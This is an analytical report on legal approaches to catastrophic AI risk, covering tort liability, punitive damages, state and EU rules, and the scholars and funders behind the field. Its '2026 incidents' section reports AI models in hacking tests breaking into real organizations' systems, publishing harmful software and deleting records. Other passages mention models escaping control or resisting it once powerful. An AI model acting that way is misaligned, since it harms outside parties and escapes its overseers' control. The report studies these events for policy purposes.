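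The two centers differ in school, donors, staff and founding date, so we cannot isolate the effect of each factor by comparing them. These factors probably reinforced one another. Open Philanthropy had good reason to fund security experts who already studied future capabilities, and the civil rights donors had equally good reason to fund lawyers who already worked on surveillance.

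## Whether lawsuits are enough or rules must come before release

Scholars who think frontier AI could cause a disaster disagree about how the law should prevent one. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave lawsuits a supporting role, mainly to fill gaps until governments write proper safety rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should play the leading role. He argued that it directly addresses the main problem, which is that AI companies take risks that would mostly harm other people.

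### Why damages weaken as losses grow

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. Suppose it is strictly liable, so being careful is no defense. The table adds the expected losses (the chance of a disaster multiplied by its cost).

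| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the company | Price plus company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program costs $190 million more than the basic one and reduces the expected loss to everyone by $1.8 billion. But the company will choose the basic program because it can lose at most its own $5 billion.

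Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law would do better here because a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing, which would give it a reason to spend more on safety. On his figures, though, that incentive may be too weak. If courts demanded the comprehensive program, the company would pay $200 million to comply, or $60 million to buy the basic program and risk being held liable. He accepts that no form of liability can deal adequately with losses this large.

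Insurance could help by adding to the money available. Weil would make developers carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to the Berkman Klein Center's listing for his February 2026 talk at Harvard, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. In the example, a policy of about $33 billion would make the comprehensive program the cheapest choice if the insurer judged the risks correctly and set premiums to match. For comparison, the pool that would pay for an American nuclear accident holds about $16 billion.

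Insurers tend to avoid covering such losses. Ordinary policies, for example, exclude war and nuclear accidents. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, has offered them optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability coverage.

Weil points out in Noema magazine that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would put the loss above $10 trillion. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. In the worst case, no one could sue because neither survivors nor courts would remain.

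A smaller disaster could also make the next one more likely. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has caused enormous harm and is waiting for a trial that will probably ruin it. Its best hope of survival may be to rush out an even more powerful model and earn enough to pay the damages.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. When a company's conduct causes a smaller accident that it can afford to pay for, the court would add a sum for the uninsurable risk that the same conduct created.

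Suppose a company releases an AI agent that has a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. A court could never collect damages for the disaster after it happened, so it has to charge the company for that risk after the accident. Since the accident happens only one time in ten, the court would award ten times the $100 million, or $1 billion, on top of the $20 million for the accident itself. Before the release, the company would expect to pay $102 million, which is the expected cost of both risks.

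Suppose that better monitoring would cost $30 million and halve both risks. With ordinary damages, the monitoring would save the company about $1 million, so the company would not buy it. Under Weil's rule, it would save the company $51 million, which is more than it costs.

The award depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in a million, the right award would be $100 million instead of $1 billion, and no jury could tell which figure was right from the evidence of a single accident. Posner had the same difficulty when he tried to estimate the odds of catastrophes. Weil could reasonably reply that ordinary damages treat the cost of the disaster as almost zero, which is certainly wrong.

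A company might also find a cheap filter that prevents the small accident but does nothing about the disaster. The company would save almost $102 million while leaving the public in nearly as much danger and without a warning. Weil acknowledged this problem in an online discussion. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Courts would then have to decide which precautions do both, and AI researchers often disagree about that.

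Some disasters may come without warning, for example if an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with both such risks and races between companies. If one company's release leads its rivals to cut corners on safety, no court will make that company pay for the rivals' accidents.

American law would have to change a good deal for the plan to work. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law usually requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Some of these limits are constitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be valid, and the award in the example is 50 times the loss. A 1993 case gives Weil some support.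 The Court upheld a $10 million award for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts for this purpose, and almost all of the $10 trillion loss in the example would have fallen on other people.

A legislature cannot remove a constitutional limit, though it could try to collect similar sums through fees or fines. The approach may have limits even without the legal obstacles. In an economic model by Chen and colleagues, charging companies more than the harm they actually caused in ordinary cases can make them more careful, but when research can be aimed specifically at reducing extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best result and regulation can do better.

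### What existing tort law can reach

Ramakrishnan had earlier examined existing law with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). The report was meant to help developers and policymakers understand what a company might owe if its model caused large-scale harm, or if someone used the model to cause it. It covers negligence, products liability, public nuisance and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, along with defenses based on free speech and Section 230. Tort law varies considerably from state to state, so two people hurt in the same cyberattack could get different results.

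One difficulty they discuss is that a criminal may come between the developer and the victim. If a terrorist uses a stolen model to make a weapon, the developer will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. Courts do not always accept this argument. In 2001, anthrax mailed to a Florida newspaper company killed an employee. His widow sued over security at the government laboratory that she believed was the source of the anthrax. The Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that a laboratory has a duty to protect such material from theft. A court could hold that a developer has the same duty to protect a dangerous model.

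The victims would also have to prove that the attacker used this model. Ramakrishnan notes that this is easier when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it can keep records of use. If the company lets anyone download the model, there may be no records. Companies can therefore be better protected from lawsuits when they choose the riskier kind of release.

Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as courts do to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness. Courts reserve this rule for uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when people are careful. Ramakrishnan thinks frontier AI may not qualify for long, because many companies will soon offer models with powerful hacking abilities. He also sees no clear line between a model that can attack a power grid and one that can find mistakes in code.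 Strict liability also would not account for the benefit of defenders using the same model to fix their software.

Weil reasonably replies that a negligence claim depends on identifying a precaution the company should have taken, and there may be none if nobody knows how to predict or prevent some kinds of behavior in an advanced model. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI company argued in its defense that it could not have prevented its model's dangerous behavior, which would be an awkward argument to make to a jury. He seems to be right about the law, but judges may hesitate to rule that a company should not have released a product that millions of people find useful.

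### The case for rules in advance

Lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for danger. If engineers find that a model sometimes helps people plan attacks, a plaintiff may later use their report to persuade a jury that the company knew of the risk, and the company may owe punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reason not to test them. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because most people who could discover the dangers work for the companies that create them.

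Legislators could reduce the problem by making companies that failed to investigate pay extra damages, or by making their directors personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts this would be enough. He wants laws that require developers to study and reduce their risks, and that give independent experts the power to check. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that some risks arise while a company is still developing a model, because someone could steal the model or it could escape control. It also notes that outsiders often can't see developers' practices.

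An article in Lawfare proposes combining advance rules with lawsuits, as US law does for drugs. Regulators would review a model before its release, and people it harmed could still sue.

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted advance rules for frontier developers, although none of them requires a license before release.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover even models used only internally. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

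New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Starting in January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from developing and using the models, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. Most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to Euronews (2026).

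Europe has postponed its rules for many everyday systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, will not apply until December 2027. The law therefore applied to frontier models before it applied to the kind of software the American centers had spent years studying.

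The American penalties are small. A $1 million fine would hardly affect the developer in the table, which saves $145 million by choosing the basic safety program over the comprehensive one. The state laws are more useful for the information they make companies disclose. A published plan gives regulators, insurers and juries a standard for judging the company, and a company that must report an incident cannot protect itself by staying silent.

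The state laws also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and called for a federal law to override those that conflict with national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order itself left SB 53 in force.

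### Dickinson's case for waiting

Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska, also a fellow in Stanford Law School's technology program, opposes most efforts to write new law for AI. His *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. His examples include the printing press, comic books and video games. Members of Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024.

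Dickinson argues that general rules on harm, fraud, contracts and crime can already govern new technology, and that judges should adapt them case by case. He thinks legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving field to write detailed rules for it. He also argues that large companies will influence such rules and can use them to keep out competitors. He expects the rules to become outdated because changing them is slow and legally risky for agencies. He wants any changes to the law to be rare, modest and general.

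Some of this applies to the new laws. SB 53's computing threshold could become obsolete if companies learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, although a state agency must review the law's definitions every year. Companies also write their own safety plans, which gives them a good deal of control over what the law requires of them. But the revenue threshold exempts small competitors from the main duties.

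His argument is weaker for very large losses. Comic books could not cause mass deaths, so waiting to regulate them risked little. Drugs and nuclear power are closer comparisons, and in both fields Congress chose advance rules that have lasted for decades. Judges can adapt the law case by case only if someone survives to sue and the defendant can pay. If legislators know too little about AI, the sensible response is to require companies to disclose more, which takes much less foresight than writing a rule about how to build a model.

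### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 records of its own tests. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In August it found another incident, from January, and widened its search to 481 million records. It found no others as serious.

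The tests measured hacking ability. Anthropic gave more details in a September assessment. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. One model published harmful software that outside computers installed. Another attacked a real company and deleted records.

Anthropic at first regarded these incidents mainly as operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goals beyond the tasks. In a simulated version of one test, the worst model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

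Products liability would not help the victims, because it covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. Here the developers were testing models internally, and the people harmed did not have to be customers. Ramakrishnan had identified this gap for models that companies use only internally.

Negligence law doesn't require a sale. Connecting a model to the internet by mistake during a hacking test looks careless, though Anthropic could try to share the blame with the outside partner that built the tests. Showing the right kind of loss would be harder. In 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because he had not damaged or slowed its computers. Ramakrishnan warns that a company may likewise have no tort claim if a model enters its database without damaging anything, even if the company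 spends heavily investigating the break-in. The company that lost records would have a better case.

He suggests that courts create a new duty based on computer crime law. He would also let juries infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime for a person. Both changes would help here, but courts might take years to adopt them.

These incidents are close to what Weil means by a near miss, because the losses were apparently small enough for the companies to pay and the conduct may point to a much larger risk. They also illustrate the problem he sees with cheap filters. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. A company that fixed only the connection would avoid further lawsuits but still have a reckless model. Anthropic says it is also changing its training and monitoring, but the threat of damages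 alone might not have led it to do so.

Computer crime law is a poor fit for what happened in 2026. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The engineers apparently did not intend the models to enter real systems, and prosecutors cannot charge a model. Victims can sue under the same statute, but they too must show that someone violated it. The proposals to judge AI by an objective standard, or to treat it as a "legal actor", would address this gap. Dickinson uses the statute as a case study of the dangers of writing law for a particular technology. It does seem too closely tied to human hackers to cover the 2026 events, although the older and more general law of negligence also has gaps.

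The Federal Trade Commission has more room to act, because it can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid, even if no harm has occurred yet. It could be deceptive for a company to promise the public safer testing than it carried out. But the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general rule against unfair or deceptive practices, and it would have to explain how a break-in at another business harmed consumers.

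California's new law, SB 53, may not have required the companies to report the incidents. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the companies reported neither. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but Anthropic found no such attempt in its cases. The state might have a stronger claim if a company had broken promises in its published safety plan.

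In Europe the main question is whether the AI Act covers testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". Accidentally connecting a test to the internet fits that exception poorly, because the exception seems meant for tests that companies deliberately run outside the laboratory. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from development. The two articles are hard to reconcile if a company can ignore those risks until it releases the model.

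The Commission has not yet settled the question. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, asking among other things whether developers test models in environments the models cannot escape. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

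Dickinson could fairly point out that laws from 2024 and 2025 already fit the events of 2026 badly. But legislators could fix much of this with small changes, such as requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if no one is hurt. Lawsuits would not have been a substitute for such a rule, because Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and a company worried mainly about damages would have had good reason not to look.

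## Legal scholars who moved into frontier-risk work

Several scholars who want rules for frontier AI spent years on older subjects such as copyright, government agencies and police searches. Frontier-risk work means research or advocacy on large-scale harm from the most advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. A scholar counts as having moved into it only if they have an earlier record in technology law or public law. Lawrence Lessig, who founded Stanford's Center for Internet and Society and now teaches at Harvard, clearly qualifies. The Harvard students who started what is now the Institute for Law & AI do not, because they were interested in catastrophic risk from the start. Most of the other scholars who moved into this work teach outside the five schools.

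### Lawrence Lessig and the OpenAI employees

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast the future of AI there, refused in 2024 with about $1.7 million at stake. Lessig, who had earlier represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered to help for free. By June he represented 15 former OpenAI employees, according to Gazetteer SF. He relied on ordinary employment law, arguing that California treats vested stock options as wages, so a company cannot make workers sign something new to keep them.

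That month, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Lessig represented some of them and explained the idea to a fellow law professor in a podcast, *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024). Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried these employees was legal. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the agreements. The Institute for Law & AI credits the controversy with helping persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed their own whistleblower law, and a federal bill followed. We can't tell how much of this was due to Lessig.

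In August 2024 Lawrence Lessig joined the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in supporting SB 1047, a California bill on AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill the bare minimum. They noted that it required no license and did not make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe.

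Members of Congress had complained that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, replied that nobody should reject a bill about wildfires because it does nothing about floods. He added that California had seen more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them about the problems the members had listed. This is a good answer to the claim that a legislature must choose between present and future harms, though a count of bills doesn't measure how much time legislators gave to each kind of harm.

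Under the bill's central duty, which was an old one, developers had to take reasonable care to keep their models from creating an unreasonable risk of disaster. Lessig founded Creative Commons, which promotes free licenses for creative work, but he did not want to excuse developers who give their models away. He argued that software licenses, which often disclaim liability, do not limit the duties tort law imposes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

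Lessig kept working with people from OpenAI. In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, Goldman (2025) reports that Lessig filed the former employees' request to take part in Musk's case against the company. Their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. A jury ruled against Musk in May 2026.

In fall 2025, Lessig taught a course on AI and national security emergencies with Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard colleague who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, helped teach several classes. According to Harvard Law School, the course covered cybersecurity, lawful government surveillance, and officials' powers in a crisis. Lessig distinguishes people who might use AI to make bioweapons or commit massive fraud from "runaway" systems that nobody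 can control. He sees a parallel with the nuclear arms race but expects AI to be harder to contain, partly because private companies are building it.

Lawyers had no record of frontier AI to study, but students in the course could read existing laws on hacking, surveillance and emergencies and ask whether those laws would still work if a model escaped its developer's control.

### How Jonathan Zittrain's subject changed

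Jonathan Zittrain, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, helped plan Lessig and Goldsmith's course. In spring 2019 he had taught a very different one with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Bowers, in *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in AI (Spring 2019)*, lists its three problems as fairness, interpretability and adversarial examples. Interpretability is whether people can understand how a system reaches its results. Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often very slightly, to fool an AI system.

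The course spent three classes on each problem, one each on its causes, its effects and possible solutions. According to the course description, adversarial examples had not yet appeared outside the lab. One-third of these classes therefore dealt with a weakness that researchers had demonstrated but that had not yet hurt anyone.

*Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Harvard Law School's description of a spring 2026 course that Zittrain's center also lists, divides the public debate among three communities. Accelerationists generally believe that AI will dramatically improve human life. "Safetyists" worry about catastrophe. Skeptics doubt that AI will transform the world and would concentrate on existing problems, such as bias. In 2019 every student had studied fairness as one of the main problems of AI, but the 2026 course presented a focus on bias as the skeptics' position.

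The Berkman Klein Center's page for the course *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists five talks in a related speaker series. Gabriel Weil spoke on tort law and catastrophic risk, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale took part in another talk, and a third was about lawsuits for safe AI. None of the talk titles mentions bias or discrimination, although skeptics may have spoken in the course. The course is stronger evidence of a change than the talks are.

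Zittrain has applied the accountability framing to a frontier model, though he has not become a safetyist. He told Harvard Law School that experts disagree even about what AI can do now, and that many of the hardest questions "aren't owned by anyone", including who should bear risks that affect everybody. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, he discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that could exploit serious software flaws and was not yet public. He would not judge its abilities until independent researchers could test it. But he pointed out that the companies that write software do not pay the full cost of securing it, which is normally a reason for government to step in.

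### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Anthropic's trust

Cuéllar came to frontier-risk work through government. He co-wrote the 2020 Stanford-led study of how federal agencies use AI, and he served on the California Supreme Court until 2021. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier models. Cuéllar led the group with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

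Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that outsiders test models, and that companies report serious incidents. It also argued that policymakers can act on good evidence of a danger before it causes harm, just as people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. California's SB 53, passed three months later, included several of the group's ideas.

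The two studies cover different kinds of AI, but under both sets of proposals the people responsible for a system would have to produce evidence about it. The 2020 team wanted agencies to check their software against decisions made without it. The 2025 group wanted companies to report incidents so that the state could learn about dangers it could not see on its own.

In January 2026 Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses members of the company's board and advises it on risk. Anthropic (2026) says that trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees in consultation with it. Cuéllar took the post seven months after his group's report, and SB 53 applies to Anthropic. He planned to return to Stanford that summer to run a research center and a scholarship program.

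Law professors had helped design the trust. John Morley of Yale Law School was one of Anthropic's outside lawyers. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, write that Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School also worked closely on the trust. Feldman, a constitutional scholar, had earlier helped Facebook create its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. In both cases he advised a company on how to give outsiders some power over it.

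The trust holds a special class of shares that let it choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the rules without the trustees' consent. The company and some long-term stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, but it gives the public no similar right. TIME cites Anthropic's general counsel as saying that even the directors chosen by the trust owe duties to stockholders. Feldman told the magazine that he had great hopes for the design but that "even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work".

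Another Harvard law professor, Jesse Fried, and a doctoral student, Idan Reiter, have questioned such arrangements. They compare AI companies with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board fought with its owner, Unilever. According to Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever given a guardian of their mission power over investors. One of these arrangements failed, another nearly collapsed, and the third, Anthropic's, faces a new test because the company has filed to go public. Three cases are too few to show what will happen to Anthropic, but they suggest that its trust is a weak substitute for a law that an outside body can enforce.

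### Starting with frontier risk at Harvard and Yale

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) grew out of a Harvard Law School group devoted to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good. Members had the idea in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard in 2019 and started the Legal Priorities Project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. The project became a nonprofit in 2020.

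O'Keefe comes closest to having moved into frontier-risk work, because he worked on pretrial risk scores as a student. But he did that work in 2018, the year members had the idea for the new group, so his two interests probably overlapped. He later led a policy team at OpenAI and is now the institute's director of research.

*Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024) gives the best account of how the group worked. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, attended 59 of the group's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed 53 people from the wider movement to prevent existential risks, meaning events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

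The Legal Priorities Project started by comparing problems, whereas a clinic starts with a client. Its members asked how much harm a problem could do, how many people were already working on it, and whether anyone could make progress. False accusations of benefits fraud would rank well on the last question, but an engineered pandemic could hurt far more people and had far fewer lawyers working on it. Bliss cites earlier research that found that only 14% of public interest law organizations used extensive formal procedures to make such choices.

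The group studied pandemics and the design of public institutions before it decided that AI was the most important legal problem. It also looked into lawsuits, and hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer. It later turned mainly to advising on legislation and regulation, perhaps partly because of the rules on standing, at least in the United States.

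The institute is now independent of Harvard and has its main offices in Washington and in Cambridge, England. One team works on US policy, another works on the EU's AI Act, and a third does longer-term research on ideas such as law-following AI. Former fellows have since worked for the US government, the EU's AI Office and leading AI companies.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, at Yale, also seems to have come to AI through frontier risk. He trained in philosophy and law, and his main papers on AI, which began to appear in 2024, concern large-scale harm. But he analyzes it with ordinary tort concepts, such as reasonable care, causation and the duty to guard dangerous materials.

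### The 2023 workshop and the scholars from other schools

The largest group of newcomers formed outside the five schools, around the August 2023 workshop at the Center for AI Safety. The table lists the eight people who wrote the research agenda that followed.

| Scholar | Law school | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Yonathan Arbel | Alabama | Private law, including liability |
| Ryan Copus | Missouri–Kansas City | Civil procedure, algorithms |
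| Kevin Frazier | St. Thomas, later Texas | Emerging technology |
| Noam Kolt | Hebrew University | Law and computer science |
| Alan Rozenshtein | Minnesota | National security, at the Justice Department |
| Peter Salib | Houston | Constitutional law, economics |
| Chinmayi Sharma | Fordham | Internet governance, cybersecurity |
| Matthew Tokson | Utah | Police searches, internet law |

Rozenshtein, Sharma and Tokson clearly moved into frontier-risk work from technology or public law. Salib had also written a 2022 article about using machine learning to counteract discrimination. Sharma's research on holding platforms accountable and Tokson's on police searches would have fitted well at Georgetown or Berkeley, so their subjects do not explain why scholars at the older centers were missing from the list. The organizers may have invited people they knew. The eight authors were also fewer than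 half of the attendees.

Arbel and colleagues wrote that AI safety had grown partly out of earlier legal work on the ethical use of AI. They also announced the Center for Law & AI Risk, where scholars could present drafts, much as privacy scholars do at the conference Berkeley helps organize. Arbel, who has a Harvard doctorate in law, is one of the center's directors and is affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), according to LawAI's *Prof Yonathan A. Arbel*.

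Frazier wrote a model course for other professors to copy. It starts with the catastrophes AI might cause. Students then choose a risk, propose a remedy, and write a memo to an official who could adopt it. In Open Casebook's *A template syllabus*, he says the people he hopes to train are like emergency planners, and he thanks the Legal Priorities Project for its encouragement.

Legal scholars who share a concern about catastrophe still disagree on policy. By mid-2025 Frazier and Rozenshtein were arguing that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI safety. A commentary published by LawAI answered that shutting out the states would lead to worse rules. It added that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE bill would not have burdened small startups, because both applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training.

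Gillian Hadfield had moved into frontier-risk work several years before the workshop. She is an economist and lawyer who had studied why the legal system serves ordinary people so badly. In 2018 she and her son, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, compared alignment to contracts, a comparison the 2024 agenda later took up. She also advised OpenAI on policy. She later proposed that governments license private regulators and let them compete to oversee AI companies. SB 813, a California bill, took a similar approach, and Hadfield and Lessig signed a letter from Hinton, Bengio and colleagues in support of it.

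Weil worked in climate policy before he began writing about AI. He earned his law degree at Georgetown and worked for the White House Council on Environmental Quality, among other bodies. The change of subject was small, because a polluter and a careless AI company can both profit from risks that other people bear.

### Who paid

Much of the money for this work came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that first funded Georgetown's CSET. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings on advanced AI. A law school could therefore get substantial support for frontier-risk work only four months after donors announced the AI ethics fund at Harvard, but it is still unclear whether any of the five schools asked for such support.

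Open Philanthropy later gave the Legal Priorities Project $170,000 for general support and provided a separate $75,000 for a summer fellowship in law and AI. It also gave $846,265 to the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which tries to build up AI law as an academic field, and $19,783 to Weil's university for his research. The five grants total about $2.6 million, less than a third of what the Berkman Klein Center received from the AI ethics fund.

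Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a list based on tax filings, shows grants to the project of about $155,000 in 2021 and $5.3 million in 2024. Nearly all of the 2024 money came through the National Philanthropic Trust, which passes on gifts from other donors, so the original donors can't be identified from the list. The students had started the project years before the large grants arrived, so those grants do not explain why they chose the subject.

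Arbel, Salib and Frazier, the scholars from the 2023 workshop, made an early request for money to hold a symposium at a leading law review. They hoped it would give AI safety more prestige among law professors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, backed a grant through Manifund, a website that lets chosen experts give away donors' money, but Manifund could not pay because it had already spent its funds for the year.

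Lessig represented the OpenAI employees for free, so money is a poor explanation for his move. Morley and Feldman, by contrast, were advising Anthropic when they worked on its trust, which is a reason to read their praise of the design with some caution.

### Why they moved

Judging by the dates, legal scholars seem to have come to frontier-risk work by two routes. The Harvard students chose it years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when they had little to go on except arguments about probability and scale. Apart from Hadfield, most of the established scholars moved after the release, and several had specific reasons of a kind familiar to lawyers. Lessig had clients who said they had seen the danger from inside a company, and Cuéllar had a request from a governor.

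The advocates Bliss met thought that even a modest chance of the world ending justified working to prevent it, especially when few others were. They did not claim that this was very likely to happen soon. They knew the objection that present problems should come first. One said that lawmakers ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

Some of them also saw the work as a continuation of their earlier efforts for social justice. Civil rights lawyers speak for people whom those in power ignore, and people who have not been born are especially easy to ignore. One advocate wanted to "treat everyone as equal, not just in space, but also in time". The comparison has an obvious weakness, because future people, unlike Bauserman, cannot tell their lawyers what they want or dismiss them for getting it wrong.

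The advocates also differed from civil rights lawyers in strategy. Many worried that a mass campaign would make existential risk a partisan issue and weaken their careful way of choosing priorities. Bliss thought this was a problem, since public support has helped other legal movements succeed and kept their lawyers accountable.

John Bliss's university paid for the study, but he is not entirely an outsider to LawAI, the organization he observed. LawAI's *Prof John Bliss* now lists him as an affiliate. A bigger limitation is that he studied people who had already chosen frontier-risk work, so the study cannot show why Calo and Tucker, who knew the main arguments, were not persuaded.

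An interest in catastrophe did not always lead legal scholars into work on frontier risk. Cass Sunstein of Harvard, who also worked on discrimination by algorithms, wrote two books on how governments should deal with worst cases. Bliss notes that the books did not draw on research about existential risk, even though Sunstein was one of the country's two most cited legal scholars. The other, Richard Posner, had written about superintelligent machines in 2004.
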